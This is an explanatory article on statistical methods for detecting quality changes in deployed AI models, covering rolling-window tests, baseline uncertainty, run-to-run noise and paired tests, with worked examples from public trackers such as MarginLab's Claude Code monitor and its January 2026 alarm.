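# Detecting quality changes in deployed AI models: rolling windows, fixed thresholds and detection delay

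## What does it mean to monitor a deployed model for a change in quality?

A deployed AI model is one that a company runs on its servers and offers to users through an app or a programming interface (API). Monitoring its quality means repeatedly giving it tasks, scoring the answers, and deciding from the scores whether the model has changed. This decision is statistical because language models answer with some randomness, so a score can fall from one day to the next even when the model hasn't changed. Statisticians have worked on the same problem since at least the 1950s, when they wanted to detect whether a production line had started making bad parts.

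Monitoring is needed because users and AI companies repeatedly disagree about whether a deployed model has become worse. By July 2023 many ChatGPT users were convinced that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had deteriorated, and OpenAI denied having degraded it, as Narayanan and Kapoor recounted in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand, but confirmed that two bugs had lowered it. A year later the commentary site The AI Downside was still collecting complaints from the forum Hacker News that models had quietly become worse. According to its article *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), users also complained that nobody outside the companies could prove it.

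Users' reports and providers' statements don't settle whether a model's quality has changed, because people who use a chatbot more also notice more of its limitations, and a provider can be unaware of its own bug. Raw scores don't settle it either. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gave about 100 short tests to 16 models over two weeks in August 2026, testing most of the models daily. Every model's score fluctuated, enough to change the ranking on some days, but none showed a consistent trend. In an earlier trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly from one day to the next, and two days later OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests a connection, but one slight dip is weak evidence when every model's score fluctuates.

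### What can change behind an unchanged name

A deployed model has several parts, and its provider can change most of them without changing the model's name. Further training replaces the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Servers can also store and multiply the same weights at lower numerical precision, which saves computation and may change some answers. Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how long they work on a problem before answering. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text. It is part of the harness, the software around a model, including its prompts, tools, settings and context handling. The serving system can also fail, for instance by sending requests to the wrong servers.

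Which layers a monitor covers depends on where it connects. In March and April 2026, Anthropic changed the default reasoning effort, context handling and system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code. The changes made the tool worse but did not affect the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A monitor that called the API directly could not have detected any of them.

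Older work on monitoring mostly dealt with models that stay the same while the world around them changes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) cites a 2022 study by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of the machine learning models they followed degraded over time. A common reason is that incoming data drift away from the training data. Asking a language model the same test questions every day removes that cause. The remaining possible causes are changes in the system itself or in how the monitor runs it.

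Changes also differ in shape. A new set of weights may cause a lasting step in the pass rate. A gradual rollout, or a series of small adjustments, looks more like a slow drift. A fault may last only two days and end before anyone has enough data to notice it. Some faults affect only some requests. For example, one of the 2025 bugs at Anthropic affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for about a month, with a larger impact in the last week.

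A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect because averaging dilutes it. Suppose a fault affects one request in ten and halves the pass rate on those requests, from 56% to 28%. The overall pass rate, measured by sampling all traffic, then falls by only 2.8 points, to 53.2%, even though the product is badly broken for a user whose requests keep triggering the fault.

### The change point problem

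Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives the problem its standard mathematical form. Each completed interaction at time t yields a score Z_t, which might be a pass or a fail. Up to some unknown moment κ the scores follow a distribution F₀, and from then on they follow a different distribution F₁. The moment κ is the change point. A monitor is a rule for when to raise an alarm. It computes some statistic W_t from all the scores so far and raises the alarm at the first time τ at which W_t exceeds a threshold c:

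τ = the first t such that W_t(Z₁, …, Z_t) > c

The alarm is false if τ comes before κ; if τ comes after κ, the detection delay is τ − κ. Designing a monitor means choosing W_t and c so that false alarms are rare and delays are short, without knowing whether or when a change will occur, or how large it will be. A test that compares the most recent scores with an earlier baseline is one choice of W_t among many.

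The two-distribution model is a simplification that fits a lasting step well but a slow drift badly, because a drift has no single F₁. A short fault needs a second change point, at which the scores return to F₀. Xie adds that in real use one interaction influences the next, so the change may lie in how scores depend on earlier interactions. A fixed set of separate test tasks avoids much of that difficulty, which is one reason to monitor with them instead of live conversations.

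Comparing two models once is much easier than monitoring one for a change. In a single comparison, the analyst knows which model produced each answer, collects all the data and then runs one test. In monitoring, the operator doesn't know when a change might occur and checks new data every day. Each check is another chance to mistake noise for a change.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the study that made the question famous, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 just once, on the same tasks. One task was to say whether a number was prime. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. With 1,000 questions, chance cannot explain gaps of that size. The paper also measured the noise on an opinion survey by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice.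 Repeat runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, whereas 27% of answers changed between March and June.

So the model's behaviour had changed, but there were good objections to the claim that it had become worse. The first version of the paper tested only primes, and *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, in Scientific American, reported that accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version was really checking for divisors, so the fall in accuracy reflected a change in the model's usual guess rather than a loss of skill.

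The later version of the paper, which uses equal numbers of primes and composites, still shows a fall of 33 points, so the objection explains at most part of the drop. The choice of composites probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in their range, including numbers divisible by 2 or 5, which the March version could recognise as composite. The June version also no longer wrote out its reasoning when asked, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

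The coding results depend even more on how the answers are scored. GPT-4's output ran and passed the tests on 52% of 50 programming problems in March and 10% in June. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which made the raw output fail. Once Chen and colleagues stripped the extra text, the June figure rose to 70%, higher than in March. Both June results are correct. A program that fed the raw output straight into the next step would have broken in June, while a person copying the code by hand would have been better off. A monitor detects a change in a score for one set of questions and one scoring method, and someone still has to find out what the change means.

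### How much a daily score moves by chance

Suppose a monitor gives a model 50 tasks a day and marks each one pass or fail. The pass rate is the share of tasks passed. Later scores are compared with a baseline, which is the pass rate over a long earlier record. Suppose the baseline is 56% and is known exactly. At that rate, the model passes an average of 28 tasks a day.

A single task scores 1 or 0, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(0.56 × 0.44) = 0.496. The pass rate for a whole day varies less, because lucky and unlucky tasks partly cancel. Its typical distance from the true rate is the standard error, which for independent tasks equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of their number:

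0.496 / √50 = 0.070, or about 7 percentage points

An unchanged model therefore scores between 49% and 63% on about two days in three, and below 42% or above 70% on about one day in twenty. Someone who watches this score without knowing the standard error will often see what looks like decline or recovery.

Suppose the model passes 24 tasks today, a rate of 48%. The gap of 8 points is 1.14 standard errors. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if nothing has changed. Here it is about 0.25, using the normal (bell-shaped) approximation, as do the figures below. With 20 passes, or 40%, the gap is 2.28 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.02. This is not the probability that the model is unchanged, which also depends on how often models change, something the test does not measure.

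The operator picks a significance level and treats any result with a p-value below it as a change. The conventional level of 0.05 corresponds to a threshold of c = 1.96 standard errors, or 13.7 points in this example. At this level, each day's test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if nothing has changed.

Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size. If the true pass rate drops by 10 points, to 46%, the day's score must fall below about 42% to trigger the alarm. The chance of that is only about 30%, which is the test's power for a drop of this size. The absence of an alarm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the monitor's power. On 8 November 2026, AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection*, a page of a public tracker, listed 75 active detectors across 25 models, none of which had fired. We would expect this result if no model had declined, but also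 if some had declined by less than the detectors could find.

Significance level and power describe a single test, but a monitor runs for months, so its operator also needs to know how long it takes, on average, to raise a false alarm or detect a real change. The average run length is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing changes. With one independent test a day and a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it is 1/0.05 = 20 days. Each test has a 30% chance of detecting a drop of 10 points, so the average detection delay for a lasting drop of that size is 1/0.30, or a little over 3 days, counting the first day after the change as day one.

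### Three aims that pull against each other

A false alarm every 20 days is a lot when each alarm sets off an investigation or a public accusation. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes, as the table shows. Each row assumes one test a day, using only that day's tasks.

| Tasks a day | Threshold c | Average run length | Average delay, 10-point drop | Average delay, 5-point drop |
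|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.96 | 20 days | 3 days | 9 days |
| 50 | 3 | 370 days | 17 days | 90 days |
| 200 | 3 | 370 days | 2 days | 17 days |

Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 3 standard errors increases the average time between false alarms (the average run length) from under three weeks to about a year. But detecting a 10-point drop then takes five times as long, and a 5-point drop goes unnoticed for three months on average, by which time the provider may well have replaced the model. With a fixed supply of data and a given kind of test, an operator has to trade off fewer false alarms, shorter delays and sensitivity to small changes against each other. Better tests reduce this trade-off but don't eliminate it.

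More data per day eases all three at once. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error, so at the same threshold a 5-point drop becomes as easy to detect as a 10-point drop was.

How sensitive a monitor should be depends on which changes matter. Heinrichs points out that with enough data a monitor can detect any change, however trivial, such as a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%. He proposes fixing a tolerable deviation Δ in advance and raising an alarm only when there is good evidence that the quality has moved from the baseline by more than Δ. He had in mind engineers for whom retraining or replacing a model is expensive. The same reasoning applies to a customer deciding whether to switch providers, who has little use for an alarm about a change of 0.01 percentage points.

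The other limit is the cost of running each task. GardenBench is designed to be cheap, with each test a single question and a short answer, and a complete run costs about $50. Even so, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues scheduled Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models in their set, only bi-weekly because of budget constraints. Coding tasks that take a model many minutes cost far more each, so a monitor that uses them may be limited to 50 a day.

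## How does a rolling-window test decide that performance has changed?

A monitor that can run only 50 tasks a day can get a steadier score by pooling several days of results. A rolling-window test pools the scores from a fixed number of the most recent days, dropping the oldest day when a new day's scores arrive. It compares the pass rate in that window with the baseline and raises an alarm if a gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

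### The test step by step

The operator first measures the baseline, p₀, over some days or weeks. From then on, the operator repeats four steps every day:

1. Add up the passes over the last w days and divide by the number of tasks, to get the window's pass rate p̂. With 50 tasks a day, the window holds n = 50w tasks.
2. Subtract the baseline from p̂.
3. Divide the gap by its standard error, to get z.
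4. Raise an alarm if z is further from zero than the threshold c.

If the operator treats the baseline as known exactly, only the window contributes noise:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Suppose the baseline is 56% and the model passes 175 of 350 tasks (50%) over seven days. The standard error is 0.496/√350, or about 2.65 points, so the 6-point drop gives z = −2.26 and a p-value of about 0.02. With a threshold of c = 1.96, the test raises an alarm. The same drop on a single day of 50 tasks would give z = −0.85, which would not raise one.

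This version of the test is two-sided, so a rise in performance can also trigger it. An operator who cares only about declines can alert only on declines and lower c to 1.645. The chance of a false alarm stays at 5% because it is no longer split between rises and declines. The smallest gap that triggers the weekly alarm then shrinks from 5.2 points to 4.4.

### When the baseline is an estimate

In practice, the baseline is also a sample. If the operator measured it on m tasks, luck in those tasks can produce a gap just as luck in the window can, and the two variances add:

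z = (p̂ − p̂₀) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n + 1/m))

Here p̂₀ is the measured baseline and p̄ is the pass rate over both sets of tasks. Suppose the 56% baseline in the example came from two weeks of testing, or 700 tasks. The standard error then rises to about 3.3 points, z moves to −1.84 and the p-value rises to about 0.07, so the same scores no longer trigger an alarm.

The next table gives the smallest gap, in percentage points, that triggers an alarm at c = 1.96 and a pass rate of 56%.

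| Tasks in the baseline | 1-day window (50 tasks) | 7-day window (350) | 30-day window (1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 700 | 14.2 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| 1,400 | 14.0 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Known exactly | 13.8 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

The size of the baseline matters a great deal for a 30-day window but hardly at all for a one-day window, because a single day's results are much noisier than the baseline. With a baseline of 700 tasks, the required gap is at least 3.7 points for any window length, because a longer window doesn't reduce the noise in the baseline.

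A common shortcut is to draw a 95% interval around each pass rate and treat the difference as noise if the intervals overlap. Visual Notes, a personal site that explains evaluation statistics, recommends this rule. However, the rule misses some differences that are significant at the 5% level. With samples of equal size, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors of a single pass rate, whereas the two-sample formula requires 2.77.

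### MarginLab's tracker of coding agents

MarginLab's Claude Code tracker is a widely discussed public example of a window test. MarginLab says it is not affiliated with the companies whose models it tests. After Anthropic published an account in September 2025 of the bugs that had degraded Claude, MarginLab built the tracker to detect such problems from outside.

MarginLab's tracker gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's coding benchmark. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. MarginLab uses a subset selected to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers in training. It publishes pass rates for the latest day, the last 7 days and the last 30 days, and flags a difference from the baseline when p < 0.05. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6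 Drift*, a summary on an AI news site, adds that the tracker records tokens, cost, running time and number of tool calls, which could reveal that an agent needs more work to reach the same pass rate.

The tracker always runs the newest release of Claude Code's command-line program, according to the forum user qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. It therefore measures the performance developers get from the model and the harness together, but they cannot tell from an alarm which of the two changed. Also running the same tasks through an old, frozen version of Claude Code would help to separate model changes from harness changes, at twice the cost.

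When a new model replaces the old one, MarginLab pauses the comparison to collect a new baseline. The pause is sensible because the old model's score doesn't show how well the new one should perform, but it leaves a gap in the monitoring just after a release. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* describes a second tracker, which sets its baseline to the median daily pass rate in the first 14 days after each release. Brown followed three versions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. If all three baseline periods fell within the 95 days, they took up 42 of them.

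MarginLab's published thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 are 13.8 points for 50 tasks, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. MarginLab treats each task as a Bernoulli trial, like the toss of a weighted coin, so the known-baseline formula should reproduce these thresholds. At a pass rate of 56%, 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44/n) gives 13.8 points for 50 tasks, but 5.2 for 350 and 2.6 for 1,400. No single pass rate fits all three. A threshold of 4.8 points for 350 tasks would require a pass rate of 70%, which would make the daily threshold, for 50 tasks, 12.7 points.

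MarginLab may have used a different estimate of the noise for the longer windows. Repeated runs of the same tasks can vary less than the coin-toss formula implies, as the next section explains, but that would lower the daily threshold too, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. If the coin-toss formula is right, the published weekly and monthly thresholds allow false alarms in about 7% and 8% of tests, rather than 5%.

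The tracker shows "Nominal" when the gap is below the threshold, which is easy to misread as meaning that performance hasn't changed. In a Hacker News thread from April 2026, copied on the site's front page, a commenter who had noticed a decline in Claude Opus added that the tracker showed "Nominal". There could have been a decline even though the status was correct, because a 4-point fall that lasted one week would stay under the weekly threshold and lower the monthly figure by only about 1 point.

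### The alarm of January 2026

In late January 2026 the tracker showed a statistically significant drop in the pass rate of Claude Code, which was then running Claude Opus 4.5. The pass rate over the previous 30 days was 54% on 655 runs, compared with a baseline of 58%. The post about the drop received 760 points on Hacker News, and many commenters took this as confirmation that the product had become worse.

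If the baseline is treated as known, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 1.93 points. The 4-point gap gives z = −2.07 and a p-value of about 0.04, which barely meets the rule for an alarm. Taken at face value, the percentages correspond to about 354 passes, compared with 380 expected at the baseline rate. Two more passes would have kept the gap below the threshold.

The result changes if the baseline is an estimate. With a baseline from another 655 runs, the standard error is 2.74 points, z is about −1.5 and the p-value is about 0.14. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 9.4 points to a rise of 1.4, so the results are consistent with either a real decline or no decline. Both percentages are probably rounded, but even if the gap before rounding were 5 points, it would not be significant with a baseline of that size.

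A commenter called crazygringo pointed out this problem in the discussion, which frontpage also reproduces. The tracker seemed to calculate an interval around one value and check whether the other fell outside it, although both values were uncertain. The commenter wrote that the correct procedure is to calculate an interval for the difference and check whether it excludes zero. The next table compares the rules for two samples of 655 runs from a model that passes 56% of tasks and has not changed.

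| Rule for declaring a change | Gap needed | Actual chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| New pass rate differs from a baseline treated as exact | 3.8 points | 17% |
| Interval for the difference excludes zero | 5.4 points | 5% |
| The two separate intervals do not overlap | 7.6 points | 0.6% |

How much this matters in the January case depends on the size of the baseline sample. Another commenter asked what made the chosen level a baseline, but nobody in the discussion answered or gave the number of runs behind it. For a gap of exactly 4 points to pass the two-sample test, the baseline would have needed about 6,000 runs, or four months of testing at 50 a day, and Opus 4.5 was then about nine weeks old. Even if MarginLab had tested it daily from its release and used every run outside the 655 for the baseline, z would have been only about −1.85. Unless the gap was somewhat larger before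 rounding, the alarm depended on ignoring the uncertainty in the baseline.

The real baseline was probably much smaller. A commenter, eterm, noted that the chart began on 8 January and asked whether performance was unusually high that day. Others replied that MarginLab may have just started testing then. By 29 January, when the page was last updated, the chart covered 22 days, enough for 1,100 runs at 50 a day. If the baseline was the 445 runs not counted in the 30-day figure, z shrinks to about −1.3. This is a guess, because some days may have had fewer runs or none.

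One of the weaker objections in the thread came from a commenter, aorist, who asked how the difference between 58% and 50% could be significant when the daily interval was ±14 points. The daily difference wasn't significant, since 8 points was little more than one standard error. The alarm was based on the 30-day figure, which did show a significant change.

The programmer antirez argued that the chart did not look as if the provider was secretly substituting a weaker model when its servers were busy. Such switching should produce a square wave, with scores dropping to the weaker model's level and then returning. Antirez suggested measuring the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find that level, which would usefully show how large a drop to look for. But the lack of a visible square wave is poor evidence against switching, because the daily noise of about 7 points is enough to hide a drop of 10.

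Thariq, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, also replied, saying that the team had found a fault in the harness introduced on 26 January and had rolled it back on 28 January. When asked about internal tests for degradation, Thariq said that Anthropic had them, but that harnesses were hard to evaluate because people use them for such varied tasks. The team had since added tests to catch this fault.

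There was a real fault at about the time of the alarm, but it probably explains only part of the fall. The 30-day window had about 26 fewer passes than it would have had at the baseline rate. Three full days of the fault would have affected 150 runs, and the pass rate on those runs would have had to drop to about 41% to account for all 26. The daily figure that aorist quoted was 50%, and three days at that rate would account for only 12. The remaining shortfall is well within the range of chance.

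### More tasks, or a control

Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark that inspired SWE-Bench Pro, thought that much of the tracker's movement could be noise. Press recommended using 300 tasks instead of 50 and averaging 5 or 10 runs of the whole set each day, for a total of 1,500 to 3,000 task runs. If all those runs were independent, the gap needed for a daily alarm would shrink from 13.8 points to between 1.8 and 2.5. Repeating a task adds less information about general coding ability than trying a new one, but it does reduce the noise from a model's randomness.

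In a separate discussion, MarginLab's developer agreed that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful and said that the weekly figure was more sensitive. Narrowing the daily intervals would require more tasks, which would be expensive. At API prices, the current 50 tasks a day would already cost about $100 to $150, and the schedule that Press proposed would cost roughly $3,000 to $9,000 a day. MarginLab was using a $200-a-month subscription instead.

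A cheaper improvement, which a commenter called snissn proposed, is to run the same tests on a control, such as an open-weight model. If the operator hosts the control and never changes it, any lasting fall in its score must come from the monitor, for example from a broken test environment. The operator can then subtract the change in the control from the change in the monitored model:

adjusted change = (p̂ − p̂₀) − (q̂ − q̂₀)

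where q̂ and q̂₀ are the control's pass rates in the window and the baseline period. The subtraction removes disturbances that affect both models equally, but it adds the control's own noise. If all four samples are equally large and the pass rates similar, the standard error grows by a factor of √2, about 41%. An operator may therefore prefer to use the control only as a check after an alarm.

### The effect of an unlucky baseline

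Random error in the baseline does more harm than random error in a single window. A bad week drops out of a 7-day window after seven days, but an error in a fixed baseline biases every later comparison in the same direction.

Suppose the true pass rate is 56% and the operator measures the baseline for one week, on 350 tasks. About one such baseline in eight comes out at 59% or higher. If the operator treats 59% as exact, the weekly test raises an alarm whenever that week's pass rate is below about 53.8%. An unchanged model falls below that in about one week in five, so the high baseline causes repeated false alarms. A baseline that is 3 points too low makes the test miss more real declines. If the model's true pass rate falls by 5 points, to 51%, the weekly test detects the drop only about 11% of the time, compared with 47% for an accurate baseline.

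The two-sample formula widens the threshold to allow for this uncertainty, but it doesn't make later tests independent. Two windows that share no data still share the baseline, so their z values have a correlation of n/(n + m) when nothing changes. This correlation is 0.5 when the baseline is as large as each window and 0.2 when it is four times as large. The formula's 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the baselines the operator might have drawn, so the rate with the operator's actual baseline may be well above or below 5%.

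The risk is greater if the operator knew the scores when choosing the starting point. An operator who picks a baseline period because its scores were good, or launches a tracker just after a run of good results, should expect lower scores afterwards even if the model stays the same. eterm's question about 8 January reflected this concern, though nothing in the discussion shows that MarginLab chose the date that way.

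Brown's use of the median gives some protection against a short fault during the baseline period, because one or two very bad days barely move it. But the median of 14 ordinary days is noisier than their mean. At 50 tasks a day and a pass rate near 56%, the median's standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the mean.

Brown, who sells access to many competing models, concluded that Codex had stayed flat because the baselines for its three versions were about 58%, 54% and 56%. If the Codex tracker also ran 50 tasks a day, the difference between any two of these baselines has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Three equally good versions would often produce a 4-point spread, but the figures would also be consistent with a real change of several points between versions.

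### Baselines that roll forward

An operator can avoid being stuck with a bad baseline by regularly replacing it, for example by comparing the last week with the month before it and moving both periods forward every day. In the January discussion, crazygringo guessed that MarginLab's monthly figure worked this way, with each month compared to the previous one. A rolling baseline also means the operator doesn't have to decide which period counts as normal. However, a slow decline is harder to detect because it enters the baseline as well as the window.

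If the pass rate falls steadily by δ points a day, and a window of w days directly follows a baseline of b days, the expected gap between them is:

δ × (w + b)/2

During a steady decline, the expected gap between the recent window and a rolling baseline does not grow with time. With a 7-day window, a 30-day baseline and a decline of 0.1 points a day, the model has lost 10 points after 100 days, but the expected gap is still 1.85 points, well below the 5.8 needed for an alarm. Each weekly test has roughly a 10% chance of an alarm, compared with 5% if nothing is changing. Comparing each month with the previous month increases the expected gap to 3 points, which is still below the 3.6 required. If the baseline is fixed and known exactly, the expected gap keeps growing and passes the weekly threshold of 5.2 points after about eight weeks.

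A rolling baseline can detect a sudden drop more easily, but only for a limited time. With the same 7-day window and 30-day baseline, the expected gap reaches the full size of the drop after seven days, then shrinks as the low scores enter the baseline. After 22 days, half of the baseline comes from after the change, so the expected gap for a 5-point drop is 2.5 points. After 37 days, the expected gap is zero, although the model is still 5 points worse than before the drop. If the provider then repairs the fault, the recovery will look like an improvement over the baseline.

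An operator can run both comparisons on the same data, using the fixed baseline to catch slow decline and the rolling one to catch sudden changes. The extra test requires no more model runs, but it increases the probability of a false alarm.

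## Why can daily scores vary more or less than the simple formula says?

So far, every threshold has come from the coin-toss formula, which assumes that the tasks are independent and that the model has the same chance of passing each one. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so scores from repeated runs of the same tasks vary less than the formula predicts. But server problems can lower many scores on the same day, which makes daily scores vary more. Operators will miss real declines if they overestimate this variation and get too many false alarms if they underestimate it.

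### Less noise on a frozen panel

A frozen panel is a fixed set of test questions that the operator puts to the model at every measurement. The model usually passes some of them nearly every time and fails others nearly every time. In *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, GLM-5.1 attempted the same 32 items five times. It passed 15 every time and failed one every time, so all the variation came from the other 16.

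If the model passes question i with probability p_i, the variance of that question's result is p_i(1 − p_i), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The variance of the pass rate on a panel of n questions is the mean of p_i(1 − p_i), divided by n. It can't exceed the coin-toss figure, because:

p(1 − p) = mean of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of the p_i

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first term on the right prediction noise and the second data noise. Prediction noise comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, so it doesn't move the score from day to day if the questions stay the same.

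Suppose a panel of 50 has this mix:

| Chance of passing | Number of questions | Variance of each result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 18 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.09 |

The expected pass rate is 56.4%, close to that in the usual example. The mean variance is 0.148 rather than 0.246, so the standard error is 5.4 points instead of 7.0. An operator who keeps the old threshold of 13.7 points gets a false alarm on about 1% of days but detects a 10-point drop on only 25%. Lowering the threshold to 1.96 times the correct standard error, or 10.6 points, restores the 5% false alarm rate and raises the detection rate to about 45%.

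This gain disappears if the operator draws 50 new questions from a large pool every day, because data noise returns and the coin-toss formula is correct again. Wang warns that ignoring data noise is wrong for most evaluations, because people want to measure a general ability, not performance on one set of questions. A real change on 50 fixed questions is still a change, so the warning matters less for detecting a change than for estimating how large the decline is on other tasks.

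How much a panel reduces the noise depends on the model and the tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark. An agent using the model Devstral-2 passed 63.5% of tasks on average, and its ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about half the 2.2 that the coin-toss formula gives. But an agent using Qwen3-32B had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, close to the formula's 1.9. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter. Even so, an operator should rerun the panel to measure its noise instead of assuming the noise is lower than the formula predicts.

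This affects how to judge MarginLab's alarm of January 2026. The coin-toss formula gives a z of about −1.5 when the baseline is estimated from a sample of equal size. If the tracker used the same tasks in both periods, z would be about −1.9 with the noise of the example panel and −2.9 with Devstral-2's ratio. The alarm may therefore have been stronger evidence of a drop than the −1.5 indicates, depending on how much results on those tasks vary from run to run.

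A model's answers vary even at temperature 0 (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its next word), because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server handles at the same time. Small differences then grow during a long task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 that matched for 93 tokens (pieces of words). One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory fixed the bug. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI web development, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0.

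Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. For example, a model that would otherwise answer a one-word true-or-false question correctly 90% of the time will almost always answer it correctly at temperature 0. If the model got worse and that 90% fell to 60%, its answer at temperature 0 would stay the same and the monitor would miss the decline. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces noise without this problem, but it requires more model calls.

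### Comparing results question by question

An operator with two runs of the same panel can also compare them question by question. McNemar's test, introduced in 1947, uses only the questions whose result flipped. If nothing has changed, a flip from pass to fail is as likely as a flip from fail to pass.

Suppose a model passes 31 of 50 questions on Monday and 23 of the same 50 on Tuesday. On Tuesday it fails 11 questions it had passed and passes 3 it had failed, so 14 results change. If the model is unchanged, the number of new failures among those 14 behaves like the number of heads in 14 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 11 or more is about 0.029. Treating the two days as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.054 for the same fall, so comparing the results question by question gives stronger evidence from the same data.

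In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used a one-sided version of the test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model made it worse. They tested versions of two Llama models and a Mistral model on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions, or 20,282 for the larger Llama model. If the model is unchanged, the standard error of the difference between two runs is √(f/N), where f is the share of answers that flip and N is the number of questions. This is less than half the standard error for two independent samples when accuracy is near 50% and the flip rate is 10%.

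The table shows some of the results from the test that pools all the benchmarks.

| Model and change | Answers that flipped | Drop in accuracy, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, plain rerun | 1.3% | none | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | 0.79 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |
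| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 3.2% | 0.20 | 0.063 |

Changes that should not affect quality, such as using different hardware, flipped up to 2.8% of answers, and the test correctly raised no alarm. A high flip rate alone is poor evidence of a decline because the flips may cancel out.

The smallest drop the pooled test detected was 0.29 points. Kübler and colleagues say that such drops "can be confidently attributed" to real degradation. That seems a little strong, because one p-value of 0.025 among their 17 comparisons would not be surprising by chance. The better evidence is that the same change clearly harmed the smaller Llama model.

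The paper also uses two tests that are more sensitive to a decline on only some of the benchmarks. These tests flagged a version of Llama 8B whose overall accuracy had dropped by 0.11 points. But because an alarm from any of the three tests counts, the false alarm rate could rise from 5% to as much as 15%, although it was usually below 15% in the paper's simulations.

A small monitor cannot match this sensitivity, because collecting 20,282 answers at 50 tasks a day would take more than a year. But it can make better use of its past data. McNemar's test compares only two runs, each with its own noise. If the operator has run the panel enough times to know each question's usual pass rate, comparing today's results with those rates instead halves the variance.

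### Ten runs with nothing changed

An A/A test compares a system with itself, so any difference in scores is noise. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, describes one that the engineering firm Verne Systems ran on 30 September 2026. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered the same 150 school maths problems ten times, with the same prompts, settings and provider. Its scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, a spread of 4.7 points. Ten of the 45 pairs of runs (22%) differed by at least 3 points, so a rule that treats a 3-point gap as a decline would often have raised a false alarm. A paired test on the individual problems found no significant difference between any two runs.

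This is a company's own experiment, with one small model on one day, but the scores fit the theory. Their standard deviation is about 1.7 points, compared with 3.0 from the coin-toss formula. Finding no significant pairs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 45 comparisons at the 5% level should produce only about two false alarms on average, and the pairs overlap. The test also had little power to detect small changes. Arnob estimated that a single run of the 150 problems could reliably detect only changes of at least 8.15 points, or 3.6 points with five runs of each problem.

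Running the panel with nothing changed also helps interpret other trackers. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues thought the daily fluctuations in GardenBench suggested that models may both improve and degrade after release. Noise is a simpler explanation. For about 100 tests, the coin-toss formula gives a standard error of 4 to 5 points for most of the models, though the error is probably somewhat smaller on a fixed set of questions. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but they answered only 35 questions because they couldn't process images, and the formula gives a standard error of about 6 points for that many questions.

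### More noise when scores move together

All ten of Verne's runs took place on the same day, so they couldn't show how conditions vary between days. If some of those conditions affect many tasks at once, the results are correlated. For n results that each have variance σ², where any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

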